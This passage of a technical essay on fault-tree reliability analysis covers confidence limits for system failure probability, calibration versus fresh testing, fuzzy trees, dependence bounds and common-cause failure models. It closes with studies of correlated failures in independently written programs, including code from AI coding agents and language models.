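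Even the best division is conservative, because it counts a calibration as an error whenever any component exceeds its limit, even if the other components' failure probabilities are low enough to keep the top event's probability below the calculated value. With independent calibration sets, the uncorrected 0.0159 bounds the top event's probability in the braking example in about 95% of draws, but the separate limits guarantee only 86%. Proving the higher figure requires a single confidence limit for the whole system.

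### Marginal bounds need no correction

The marginal bound of 1% behaves differently, because it already averages over the draw of the calibration set. There is no separate chance that an unlucky draw makes it wrong, so combining several such bounds uses up no confidence. If the three parts fail independently and have independent calibration sets, the tree applies directly:

h(0.01, 0.01, 0.01) = 0.010099.

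Both conditions are necessary. The top-event probability of a particular car depends on the product M₁M₂ of the two detectors' miscoverage probabilities. The average of this product equals the product of the averages if M₁ and M₂ are independent, but they may not be if the developers calibrated both detectors on the same situations. The detectors must also fail independently in a new situation, and fog, for example, could make them fail together.

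The resulting 0.0101 is much lower than the 0.018 at joint 95% confidence, but it bounds the average over all the cars the developers might have ended up with. For a single car with its three fixed thresholds, the top-event probability exceeds 0.0101 in a little under half of all draws. A regulator who approves many separately calibrated systems might care about the average, but a manufacturer with one set of thresholds needs the limit for that set.

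In the calibrated variant of the ten-module example, each module has a marginal bound of 1/301, so the top event has probability at most 1 − (300/301)¹⁰, or about 0.033. The joint 95% bound for the same modules is 0.16, as in the tested variant. The tested modules have no marginal bound of this kind because they have no random threshold to average over.

### Fuzzy fault trees

Engineers often have no failure counts and rely on expert judgement. *Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing and its Applications* (2024) uses weighted expert opinions to analyse contamination of chemical cargo and loss of steering in ships. In such work, basic events have fuzzy numbers instead of probabilities. A fuzzy number assigns each possible value a membership degree between 0 and 1. For "about 0.01", the value 0.01 has degree 1, and the degree falls towards 0 for values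 further away.

To calculate with a fuzzy number, the analyst picks a level, say 0.5, and keeps all the values whose degree is at least 0.5. This set is called the α-cut, where α is the level and is unrelated to the miscoverage rate. For the usual shapes, it is an interval. Dang and colleagues proved that, in a coherent tree, evaluating the tree with every basic event at the lower end of its α-cut gives the lower end of the top event's α-cut, and using the upper ends gives the upper end. This is the two-corner calculation repeated at each level, so an analyst who uses N levels runs an ordinary fault-tree program 2N times. The theorem also covers trees with repeated events, as long as the algorithm that evaluates the tree handles them correctly. They tested the method on 125 randomly generated trees, with 239 nodes on average and ten levels, and each took less than three seconds.

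Suppose every component in the braking tree has a triangular fuzzy number that rises from 0 to its peak at 0.01 and falls back to zero at 0.0178. At level 0.5, each component's interval is [0.0050, 0.0139], and the top event's is [0.0050, 0.0141]. At level 1, the top event's interval is the single value 0.0101, and just above level 0 it extends almost to 0.0181.

The theorem solves a problem that Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga left open in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024). Their earlier algorithm applied interval arithmetic at each level, but only to trees without repeated events, and they gave a counterexample to the obvious extension through binary decision diagrams. Many other methods approximate the product of two triangular fuzzy numbers as another triangular fuzzy number, which generally overestimates the top event's probability by an unknown amount.

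The top event's interval is still not a confidence interval. Dang and colleagues describe a membership degree as a measure of how much a value resembles "about 0.01", or of how far one trusts it. The interval at level 0.5 therefore need not contain the true probability in any particular share of repeated samples. A combination of values takes the smallest of their membership degrees, so intervals at level 0.05 for any number of modules combine into a top-event interval at level 0.05. Ten 95% confidence limits, by contrast, may hold together with a confidence of only 50%. An analyst could build each α-cut from jointly corrected confidence limits, and the top event's cuts would then have the same joint confidence. That guarantee would come from the corrected limits and the two-corner argument, and the membership degrees would serve only as labels.

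## One confidence limit for the whole system

Entering a corrected limit for each of the ten tested modules gives a system limit of 0.16. That is the top-event probability if every module fails with probability 0.0175, in which case the chance of all 3,000 module tests passing would be about 10⁻²³. A limit for the system as a whole is often much lower because, unlike this calculation, it accounts for how well each combination of failure probabilities fits the whole test record.

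Robert Buehler published the standard method in 1957, for the product of two probabilities estimated from pass/fail tests. *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests* (Dinev, 2015) notes that reliability engineers have applied it widely while statisticians hardly knew it, and that another author reinvented it in 2010.

### Buehler's construction

Suppose part i goes through nᵢ independent tests and fails xᵢ of them. An outcome is the full list of failure counts.

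1. Before testing, rank all possible outcomes from best to worst. Ties are allowed.
2. Run the tests and observe the outcome x.
3. For each combination p of component failure probabilities, calculate the probability of an outcome that ranks at least as well as x.
4. Discard every combination for which this probability is below δ. The limit is the largest top-event probability h(p) among the combinations that remain.

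With δ = 0.05, this gives a 95% upper limit. For a single part, with test outcomes ranked by number of failures, it is the Clopper–Pearson limit.

To see why the limit is valid, let p be the true combination and add up the outcomes' probabilities under p, starting from the best outcome in the ranking. Once the total reaches δ, step 4 no longer discards p, so the limit is at least h(p). The limit can therefore be too low only for outcomes ranked above that point, whose total probability is below δ.

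Buehler's limit is also the smallest possible for its ranking of outcomes. Suppose another limit V never falls as outcomes get worse, and V(x) is lower than Buehler's limit for some outcome x. Then some combination p has h(p) > V(x) and gives outcomes at least as good as x a total probability of at least δ. V is below h(p) for all of those outcomes. Lowering the failure probabilities slightly raises the total probability of those outcomes above δ while h(p) still exceeds V(x), so V is too low with probability greater than δ.

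Harris and Soms (1980) prove both properties for coherent systems in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*. Lloyd and Kabaila (2003) point out in *On the Optimality and Limitations of Buehler Bounds* that Buehler's original construction is not well defined in general, and modern definitions differ from it slightly. In *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, Li (2026) uses a version that also covers parts with dependent failures, if the analyst can write down the probability of each outcome.

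The fourth step is the difficult one because a computer has to find the worst remaining combination, and a search that stops early gives a limit that is too low. Li gives an example of a system that fails if either of its two parts fails. The parts were tested six and eight times without a failure. The correct 90% limit on the system's failure probability is 0.319, compared with 0.583 from Bonferroni-corrected component limits. A search that stopped at a failure probability of 0.15 for each part would give 0.2775. If the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the system fails with probability 0.28, and all 14 tests pass 11.3% of the time. The limit would then be wrong in at least 11.3% of test campaigns, more than the 10% that a 90% limit allows. Li's algorithm avoids this by discarding a region of combinations only after proving that nothing in it can affect the limit, so the limit errs on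 the high side whenever the search stops. So far he has run it only on systems of one or two parts.

### The choice of ranking

Buehler's limit is optimal only for the chosen ranking of possible outcomes. Kabaila and Lloyd (2000) prove in *When do best confidence limits exist?* that for discrete data, such as failure counts, there is generally no upper limit that is better than all others with the same coverage.

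Take an OR gate with two parts, one tested 10 times and the other 100 times. One natural ranking uses the estimated system failure probability, 1 − (1 − x₁/10)(1 − x₂/100), and another uses the total number of failures. The 95% limits are:

| Failures in 10 tests | Failures in 100 tests | Ranked by estimate | Ranked by total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2589 | 0.2589 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2593 | 0.394 |
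| 1 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.394 |

Both columns give valid limits. Ranking by total failures treats one failure in 100 tests as no better than one failure in 10, which makes the limit in the second row looser. Breaking a tie without otherwise changing the ranking can tighten the limit but never loosen it, because it can only reduce the number of outcomes that rank at least as well as the observed one.

For large samples, ranking outcomes by an approximate upper limit gives a less conservative result than the usual ranking by the estimate, as Kabaila (2001) proves in *Better Buehler confidence limits*. *The efficiency of Buehler confidence limits* (2003) extends this to show that, within a wide class of rankings, the most efficient is itself an approximate upper limit. Such a ranking depends on the confidence level, so the 99% limit can fall below the 95% limit, a problem that Kabaila and Lloyd (2004)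 examine in *Buehler confidence limits and nesting*. This cannot happen with one fixed ranking for all levels.

The analyst must rank the possible test outcomes before seeing the data. Suppose the two parts fail 3 of 10 and 20 of 100 tests. No combination of failure probabilities gives exactly this outcome a probability above 2.7%. An analyst who afterwards ranked it as the best possible outcome would discard every combination and wrongly conclude that the system never fails. Harris and Soms rule out this case by requiring that extra failures never improve an outcome's rank, but choosing among the permitted rankings after the test would still invalidate the 95% confidence level.

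Between the table's second row and its first, the estimated failure probability falls from 0.01 to 0, but the limit hardly moves because the part with only 10 tests determines it almost entirely. The distance between estimate and limit therefore grows from 0.249 to 0.259. This is a known oddity, and *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives several examples of bounds that become wider as the estimated reliability improves. The limit itself never gets worse as the rank improves.

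### The Lindstrom–Madden shortcut

For a system that fails when any part fails, engineers have long used a shortcut that needs no search. Let n₁ be the smallest number of tests on any part.

1. Estimate the system's failure probability as q = 1 − (1 − x₁/n₁)(1 − x₂/n₂)…(1 − xₖ/nₖ).
2. Pretend that the whole system ran n₁ times and failed y = n₁q times. This number need not be whole.
3. Take the Clopper–Pearson limit for y failures in n₁ tests, which is the 95th percentile of Beta(y + 1, n₁ − y).

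Harris and Soms prove that the result is never below Buehler's limit for the ranking by estimate, and equals it when y is a whole number. They also bound the error from the other side. If every part except one were perfect, an outcome would rank at least as well as the observed one as long as that part failed at most yᵢ = nᵢq times. Buehler's limit must allow for this case, so it is at least the Clopper–Pearson limit for yᵢ failures, rounded down, in nᵢ tests. The largest such value over all the parts is the lower end of the bracket. In their examples the bracket is narrow:

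| Tests per part | Failures | Confidence | Equivalent system record | Buehler's limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 3, 2 | 95% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.70 and 0.73 |
| 20, 30, 40, 25, 60 | 2, 6, 10, 8, 15 | 95% | 14.5 of 20 | 0.86 and 0.88 |
| 10, 12, 30 | 0, 3, 0 | 90% | 2.5 of 10 | 0.475 and 0.500 |

The upper end of the bracket is always the shortcut's answer. Harris and Soms used similar brackets to check a table from an unpublished report by Johns (1976) on a related problem with Poisson failure counts. Three of the eight values they compared were below the lower end of the bracket, and therefore too optimistic. In one case the table gave 5.24, but the correct limit is above 5.56.

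Suppose one of the ten tested modules had failed once in its 300 tests and the others had never failed. Then y = 1, the shortcut is exact, and the system's 95% limit is 0.0157. The Bonferroni method gives 0.17 for the same data.

### No failures in any test

When every test passes, the choice of ranking no longer matters. The clean record is the best possible outcome under any sensible ranking, so the only outcome at least as good is the record itself. Buehler's limit becomes the largest h(p) for which

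(1 − p₁)ⁿ¹ · (1 − p₂)ⁿ² · … · (1 − pₖ)ⁿᵏ ≥ δ.

In the ten-module example all the exponents are 300, so the left side equals the 300th power of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). That product is the probability that the system works, 1 − h. The condition is therefore (1 − h)³⁰⁰ ≥ 0.05, and the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The limit does not depend on the number of modules. It would be the same for one module or a hundred, with 300 clean tests each.

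When the parts have had unequal numbers of tests, the worst case is that all the unreliability is in the least-tested part, which has had n₁ tests, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n₁). Adding an eleventh module with only 20 failure-free tests would raise the system's limit from 0.0099 to 0.14, and further tests on the other ten would not lower it. In the braking example, if all three parts passed 999 fresh cases, the limit would be 0.0030. This is the path predictor's own limit, because in the worst case the detectors are perfect and all the unreliability is in the path predictor, the only part that can cause a system failure by itself.

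Saunders (1967), in *On Confidence Limits for the Performance of a System When Few Failures*, argued that a method's results should not depend on how engineers divide a system into parts, since "one man's component is another man's system". Many analysts at the time gave each part a uniform prior, which treats all values of its unknown failure rate as equally plausible before testing. Saunders showed that if no part fails in testing, the confidence that the total failure rate is below any given value shrinks to zero as the number of parts grows. With 300 failure-free tests of each module, uniform priors on the failure probabilities give a 95% upper limit on the system's failure probability of 0.051 for ten modules and 0.32 for a hundred. On test data for the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, with eight failures in total, the uniform prior gave a 95% lower limit on reliability of about three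 in a million, and Saunders noted that everyone responsible for the programme was at least that confident before any analysis.

His own remedy was to assume that engineers know the ratios between the parts' failure rates, though not the rates themselves. Three different assumptions about the ratios gave lower limits on reliability of 0.57, 0.41 and 0.64. Buehler's limit does not require this assumption.

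### Why calibration data do not qualify

The system limit of 0.0099 does not apply to the calibrated variant of the ten-module example, even though each module there also has 300 cases without a failure. The zero-failure argument works because bad modules are unlikely to pass all their tests. Calibration cases don't provide this evidence, because the threshold is chosen so that every model passes all of them. If an analyst entered this passing probability of 1 in step 3, step 4 would discard nothing and the limit would be 1.

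The size of the mistake follows from the known distribution of the miscoverage. If the calibration sets are independent, each module's miscoverage follows Beta(1, 300). For k modules, the system's failure probability exceeds 0.0099 exactly when a Poisson variable with mean ln 20 ≈ 3.0 is at most k − 1. This gives:

| Calibrated modules | Calibration draws in which the system's failure probability exceeds 0.0099 |
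|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The claim is almost always false for ten modules, but the mistake is easy to miss because the claim is correct for one. Each module fails with an average probability of 1/301 by design, and these probabilities accumulate as modules are added. Saunders's objection to the uniform prior therefore doesn't apply to calibrated modules. The figure of 0.051 is far too pessimistic for tested modules, but the failure probability of ten calibrated modules is below it in about 95% of calibration draws.

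Counting failures on fresh cases, with the ten thresholds frozen, makes the zero-failure argument valid again. But some of the new tests will probably fail. A module whose threshold is the highest of 300 calibration scores passes all 300 new cases with probability one half, because the highest of all 600 scores is equally likely to be in either set. The probability that all ten modules pass is about one in a thousand. A typical result is ten failures in the 3,000 tests, which gives a Lindstrom–Madden limit of about 0.055. To get a lower limit, developers have to raise the thresholds before the test and accept larger prediction sets.

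### Bootstrap and likelihood limits

Buehler's method needs a search over all combinations of failure probabilities, so many engineers use approximations. In a bootstrap, the computer treats the observed failure rates as the true ones, simulates the tests thousands of times, calculates the system's failure probability each time and reports the 95th percentile. Leemis points out in *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* that a part with no failures in testing never fails in the simulation, so two clean tests count as much as a hundred. For the ten tested modules, the bootstrap limit is zero.

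Leemis measured the coverage of nine methods on three parts in series, tested 23, 28 and 84 times. Each percentage in the last three columns is the share of 1,000 simulated campaigns in which the nominal 95% limit was correct.

| True reliability of each part | All tests pass | Plain bootstrap | Normal approximation | Bootstrap with uniform prior for clean parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | almost never | 95.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
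| 0.90 | almost never | 91.2% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 25.7% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 100% |

In the last row, nearly all the plain bootstrap's errors come from campaigns in which every test passes and the method puts the system's failure probability at zero. The uniform prior gives a correct limit in every campaign, but the limit is higher than it needs to be. None of the nine methods had the right coverage for very reliable parts. In Leemis's compromise, an expert guesses each part's reliability, and the method then searches for a prior that gives the right coverage at that guess. It worked up to a reliability of 0.97 per part, but it depends on the guess being good.

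*Incorporation of Asymptotic Normality Properties of the Binomial Distribution* (Rice, 1979) simulated each part's reliability from a normal distribution and counted a part with no failures as having a fraction of a failure, about 0.16 for a 95% limit. For a missile mission with eight stages and 100 tests per stage, the 90% limits were correct 91.3% of the time. On two systems with redundant parts, the 90% limits were correct only 87.8% of the time and the 80% limits only 75%.

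Likelihood methods find the system failure probabilities that fit the data nearly as well as the best estimate. They usually rely on large-sample theory, which is of little use for parts that rarely fail. On the Saturn data, Saunders's likelihood-ratio method gave a lower limit on reliability of 0.29, but it ignored every part without a failure. He noted that the limit would be the same with sixty such parts or sixty thousand.

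### Component tests and whole-system tests

The zero-failure limit of 0.0099 for ten modules is also the limit from 300 clean runs of the complete system. The first test of each module can be combined into one imaginary system run, the second tests into another, and so on. If the modules fail independently, each imaginary run is as likely to be clean as a real one, so the 3,000 module tests are equivalent to 300 system runs.

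Real runs of the whole system do not require the assumption that modules fail independently, and they also test the connections between modules. For an OR gate, though, the assumption makes little difference. The probability that at least one module fails is never more than the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, and using this sum raises the limit only from 0.00994 to 0.00998, provided the modules' tests are independent of each other.

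The limit for redundant parts depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose a system fails only if both of its parts fail, and each part has passed 300 tests without a failure. Buehler's 95% limit is the largest product of failure probabilities p₁p₂ for which (1 − p₁)³⁰⁰(1 − p₂)³⁰⁰ ≥ 0.05. The maximum is at p₁ = p₂ = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.0050, which gives a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The Bonferroni method gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Testing the whole system avoids the independence assumption, but 300 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.0099, about 400 times Buehler's. Reaching 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 121,000 such runs.

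Testing the two parts separately doesn't show whether the parts fail on the same occasions. Suppose both parts fail only in a condition that occurs in 0.4% of uses. The system would then fail with probability 0.004, 160 times the limit. Each part would still pass all 300 of its tests with probability 0.30, so both would pass with probability 0.09. The 95% confidence level does not cover this case, because the calculation assumed that the parts fail independently.

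*Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* (Maranzano and Spall, 2022) combines subsystem and full-system test results in one likelihood. Its example is an aircraft and its missile interface, with nine subsystems in series. The estimated failure probability is 0.046 from the subsystem tests alone and 0.068 from the full-system tests, which had 14 failures in 205 tests. The combined estimate is 0.059, with a 90% interval from 0.038 to 0.079. In a variation with 1,000 full-system tests, the interval's width fell from 0.041 to 0.024, but 1,000 tests of a single subsystem reduced it only to 0.040.

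They also altered the data for a reactor's emergency cooling system, which has redundant pumps and valves, so that the two kinds of test disagreed. The subsystem tests implied a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, while the whole system failed 5 of 500 tests. Their method gives a compromise estimate of 0.0042. If 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ were correct, the probability of five or more failures in 500 tests would be about 2 in 100 million. When results disagree this much, an analyst should first suspect that a subsystem estimate is badly wrong or that the parts fail together more often than the model allows. A compromise estimate can hide either problem.

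## Dependence between component failures

An AND gate can make a system's calculated failure probability a hundred times lower than that of either part, but almost all of that reduction depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently. In the braking example, each detector misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle in 1 situation out of 10,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, they miss together in about 11 situations out of 10,000. If they always miss the same obstacles, they miss together in 100 situations out of 10,000, and the second detector provides no benefit.

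### Bounds without any assumption about dependence

Let two events A and B have probabilities p and q. They cannot occur together more often than either occurs at all, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of p and q. The probability that at least one occurs is p + q − P(A and B). This cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least p + q − 1. Together,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q).

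The second line follows by subtracting the first from p + q. These are called the Fréchet bounds, after a 1935 paper by Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole had anticipated them in the nineteenth century. No narrower bounds are possible without more information, because the less likely event can lie entirely within the other, or the two can overlap as little as their probabilities allow. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist give the example of two events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. An AND gate returns 0.06 if the events are independent, but without that assumption the answer can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

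Ferson and Sentz, in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, distinguish eight assumptions that an analyst might make about dependence. For two events of probability 0.01 each, they give these results:

| Assumption | Both occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Perfect (largest possible overlap) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
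| Opposite (smallest possible overlap), or mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.02 |
| Positive (overlap at least as large as under independence) | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.0199 |
| Negative (overlap at most as large as under independence) | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.0199 to 0.02 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.00109 | 0.0189 |

The last row uses the formula P(A and B) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where ρ is the correlation between the two events. With both probabilities at 1%, this is 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ, so a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the joint failure probability. Correlation fully describes the dependence between two events, but pairwise correlations don't fully describe the dependence among three. Three detectors that each miss with probability 1% could be independent in every pair and still all miss together with probability 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected under full independence.

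Dropping the independence assumption raises the system's limit only from 0.162 to 0.175 for the OR gate in the ten-module example, with each module at its corrected limit of 0.0175. In the braking example, the top event has probability at most min(p₁, p₂) + p₃ without this assumption. If each part has a failure probability of 1%, this bound is 0.02, about twice the 0.0101 obtained under independence. With the corrected limits of 0.0178, it is 0.036 instead of 0.018. The 0.02 figure also holds for marginal bounds when the developers calibrated both detectors on the same situations, because the average of the smaller miscoverage probability cannot exceed 0.01. Adding a third detector would not lower any of the figures computed without assuming independence.

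### Linear programming for repeated events and partial knowledge

An analyst can apply the Fréchet bounds gate by gate. The resulting interval is valid even if a basic event appears twice, since two copies of one event are an extreme case of dependence, but it may be wider than necessary. For the computer with two processing units and a shared power supply, where each part fails with probability 0.01, this method gives a system failure probability between 0 and 0.02. The true probability is at least 0.01, because a power supply failure alone stops the computer.

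Theodore Hailperin, who extended Boole's work to interval-valued probabilities, showed that finding the best possible bounds generally requires linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints.

1. List every pattern of working and failed components, and give each pattern an unknown probability of at least 0.
2. Require the unknowns to add up to 1. For each component, require the patterns in which it fails to add up to its failure probability, or to no more than its upper bound.
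3. Add a constraint for anything known about dependence.
4. Find the largest possible sum over the patterns that cause the top event. For a lower bound, find the smallest.

Suppose three detectors vote, and the system misses an obstacle if at least two of them do. Each detector misses the obstacle in 1% of situations. The minimal cut sets are the three pairs of detectors, and each detector appears in two of them. Calculated gate by gate, each pair has a probability of at most 1%, which gives a bound of 3% for the system. The linear program gives 1.5%, because the average number of misses per situation is 0.03 and every system failure involves at least two. This bound is reached if each pair misses together, while the third detects the obstacle, in 0.5% of situations. Under independence the system would fail in only 0.03% of situations, but in the worst case it fails one and a half times as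 often as a single detector.

The same method shows which facts about dependence are worth establishing in the braking example:

| What the analyst knows, besides 1% for each part | Largest top-event probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0200 |
| The path predictor fails independently of each detector | 0.0199 |
| Both detectors miss together at most once in 1,000 situations | 0.0110 |
| The two detectors miss independently of each other | 0.0101 |

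The relation between the detectors accounts for nearly all of the difference. Independence of two events is a linear constraint only if their probabilities are fixed numbers, so the problem is harder when the probabilities are given as bounds. Tree size is another limit, since 20 basic events can occur or not occur in about a million combinations. Ferson and Sentz therefore combine simplification rules from interval analysis and reliability theory with simulation.

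### Shared causes

Ferson and Siegrist mention backup generators that stood side by side in New Orleans and at Fukushima, where one flood could disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its effect on an AND gate has a simple form if the parts fail independently once the conditions are fixed. Let w(z) be the share of situations with condition z, and let a(z) and b(z) be the two parts' failure probabilities in it. Then

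P(both fail) = Σ w(z) a(z) b(z) = pq + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when conditions that are hard for one part are also hard for the other. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the covariance of the errors to measure how far two redundant neural networks depart from independence.

Suppose that 2% of braking situations occur in fog, and that each detector misses 30% of obstacles in fog and 0.41% otherwise. Each still misses 1% overall. Both miss an obstacle with probability 0.02 · 0.3² + 0.98 · 0.0041², which is about 0.0018, or 18 times what it would be if their misses were independent.

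The analyst often cannot list the shared causes and their effects. The beta-factor model replaces them with one number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables every component in the group. Each component with failure probability Q then splits into an independent failure with probability (1 − β)Q and a shared event with probability βQ. The shared event appears under each component in the tree, so the analyst must simplify the logic before calculating. For two redundant parts,

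P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both detectors miss is 0.0010 + 0.000081 = 0.0011, and the top event probability in the braking example rises to 0.0111. Even β = 0.01 doubles the probability that both miss, compared with independent failures. The first term soon dominates, and adding more copies of the same part then barely reduces the probability.

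In groups of three or more, a cause may disable some components and spare others. The alpha-factor model allows for this. It defines αₖ as the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail from one cause. For a group of m components tested together, the probability of a shared failure of k particular components and no others is

Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) · αₖ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ) · Q,

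where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components. The formula is slightly different if the components are tested at staggered times.

For example, a group of three components might have 100 recorded failure events, of which 95 involved one component, 4 involved two and 1 involved all three. With Q = 0.01, the model gives Q₁ = 0.0090, Q₂ = 0.00038 and Q₃ = 0.00028. The same record contains 106 component failures, 11 of them in shared events, so β = 0.104.

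| System fails when | Independence | Alpha factors | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three components fail | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| at least two components fail | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |

The beta-factor model overestimates the probability of losing all three components because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three. It underestimates the probability of losing two because it also treats events that disable exactly two components as disabling all three, so it needs fewer shared events to account for the same number of component failures.

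Nuclear analysts can estimate these factors without knowing how often each component was tested, because the factors depend only on the proportions of failure events. The component's total failure probability comes from ordinary component data. Shared failures are rare at any one plant, so analysts pool reports from many plants and discard events that could not happen at their own. The resulting counts involve a good deal of judgement, partly because reports are often ambiguous. If two pumps were degraded but only one had stopped, an analyst might judge a single failure 60% likely and a double failure 40% likely, and add 0.6 and 0.4 to the respective counts. Analysts must also convert reports from groups of four pumps before using them in an estimate for a group of two.

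### Sparse data on shared failures

The estimate αₖ = nₖ/N, where nₖ is the number of events with k failures and N is the total, fails for small samples in a familiar way. If a pair of pumps has had ten failure events and none was shared, α₂ is zero and the model returns to independence. Bayesian analysts avoid this by adding a prior, which acts like s imaginary earlier events with shares t₁, t₂ and so on. The estimate becomes

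(nₖ + s·tₖ) / (N + s).

With ten observed events, the result depends heavily on the imaginary events in the prior. A robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers. Troffaes and Coolen do this in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees* by fixing s and allowing every possible division of the imaginary events into shares, so each αₖ lies between nₖ/(N + s) and (nₖ + s)/(N + s).

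With s = 2 and no shared failures among ten events, α₂ lies between 0 and 0.17. If Q = 0.01, the probability that both pumps fail lies between 0.0001 and 0.0029. With a hundred events and no shared failures, the upper end would fall to 0.0005. If experts agree that shared failures make up between 1% and 10% of events, the probability for the ten-event case lies between 0.00013 and 0.00042, but much of that precision comes from the experts.

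Troffaes and Coolen also apply the model directly to an AND gate. Suppose each detector missed 9 of 999 fresh test cases, and s = 2. If the detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss the next case is between 0.00008 and 0.00012. Without independence, and allowing for possible selective reporting of results, the range is 0 to 0.01. More tests of the separate detectors would not close this range, but testing them together narrows it. With one joint miss in 998 paired cases, the range is 0.001 to 0.003.

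### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. A fault tree is a special case in which the basic events are independent and the gates follow fixed logic. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) compares the two on a perception system with two sensors, where the top event is that the combined system misses an object.

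Their fault tree has four independent conditions: object size, how much of the object is hidden, its distance and traffic density. In their network, small objects and objects in dense traffic are hidden more often, and dense traffic also affects the second sensor directly. The network also allows a little leakage at the gates, so a miss by one sensor occasionally causes the combined system to fail.

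The Birnbaum importance measures how strongly a condition affects the result, as the rate at which the top-event probability rises with the probability of the condition. For hidden objects it is 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ in the tree and 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ in the network. Without dense traffic, the probability of missing an object falls to zero in the tree but only by a factor of 3.6 in the network.

The paper's tables also allow a direct check of independence. The first sensor misses 1.50% of objects and the second 1.22%, so under independence both would miss 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ of them. The network gives 1.93 × 10⁻⁴, only 6% more. Dense traffic multiplies the second sensor's miss rate by eight compared with light traffic, but raises the first sensor's rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%. A shared cause greatly increases the probability of joint failure only if it strongly affects both inputs of the AND gate. Gansch and colleagues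 chose their probabilities for illustration, so the 6% is not a measurement of real sensors.

The causal meaning of the arrows matters when engineers want to repair a dependence. In another example, a camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes, mainly because bright scenes tend to be sunny. Brightness itself slightly increases misses, so a filter that brightens every image raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. A filter that shifts images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. Both the fault tree with repeated events and the network can represent fog as a shared cause. The network is more convenient when the causes influence one another, but it needs a probability for every combination, and data on rare combinations are scarce.

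### Evidence that separately built parts fail together

The best-known test of independence used N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

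Six versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the failure rates that independence predicts about 127. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Two versions written at different universities failed on 2,297 and 936 inputs, and they failed together on 325, whereas independence predicts about two. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when numerical precision is limited. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of such systems may be lower than theory predicts, but they did not claim that voting never helps.

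In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five agent systems, using the original specification and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million runs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle containing them.

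Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three versions vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence for the method. Much of the fall comes from one version with 10,469 failures, which any two better versions outvote. The other 47 versions average 173 failures, so for them the gain from voting is modest. The reported results are consistent with a cluster of 18 versions that all fail on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups would contain at least two members of the cluster and fail on all 419 inputs. The average would then be 130.96 failures per group, compared with the 130.99 reported.

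Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on a wider range of tasks, covering 224 programming problems and five languages. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and the share rose to 71.8% on extreme inputs. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. The study's baseline treats all test inputs as equally difficult, so some of the excess reflects inputs that are hard for all the programs. This doesn't matter for an AND gate, because the system fails whatever the reason for the joint failure.

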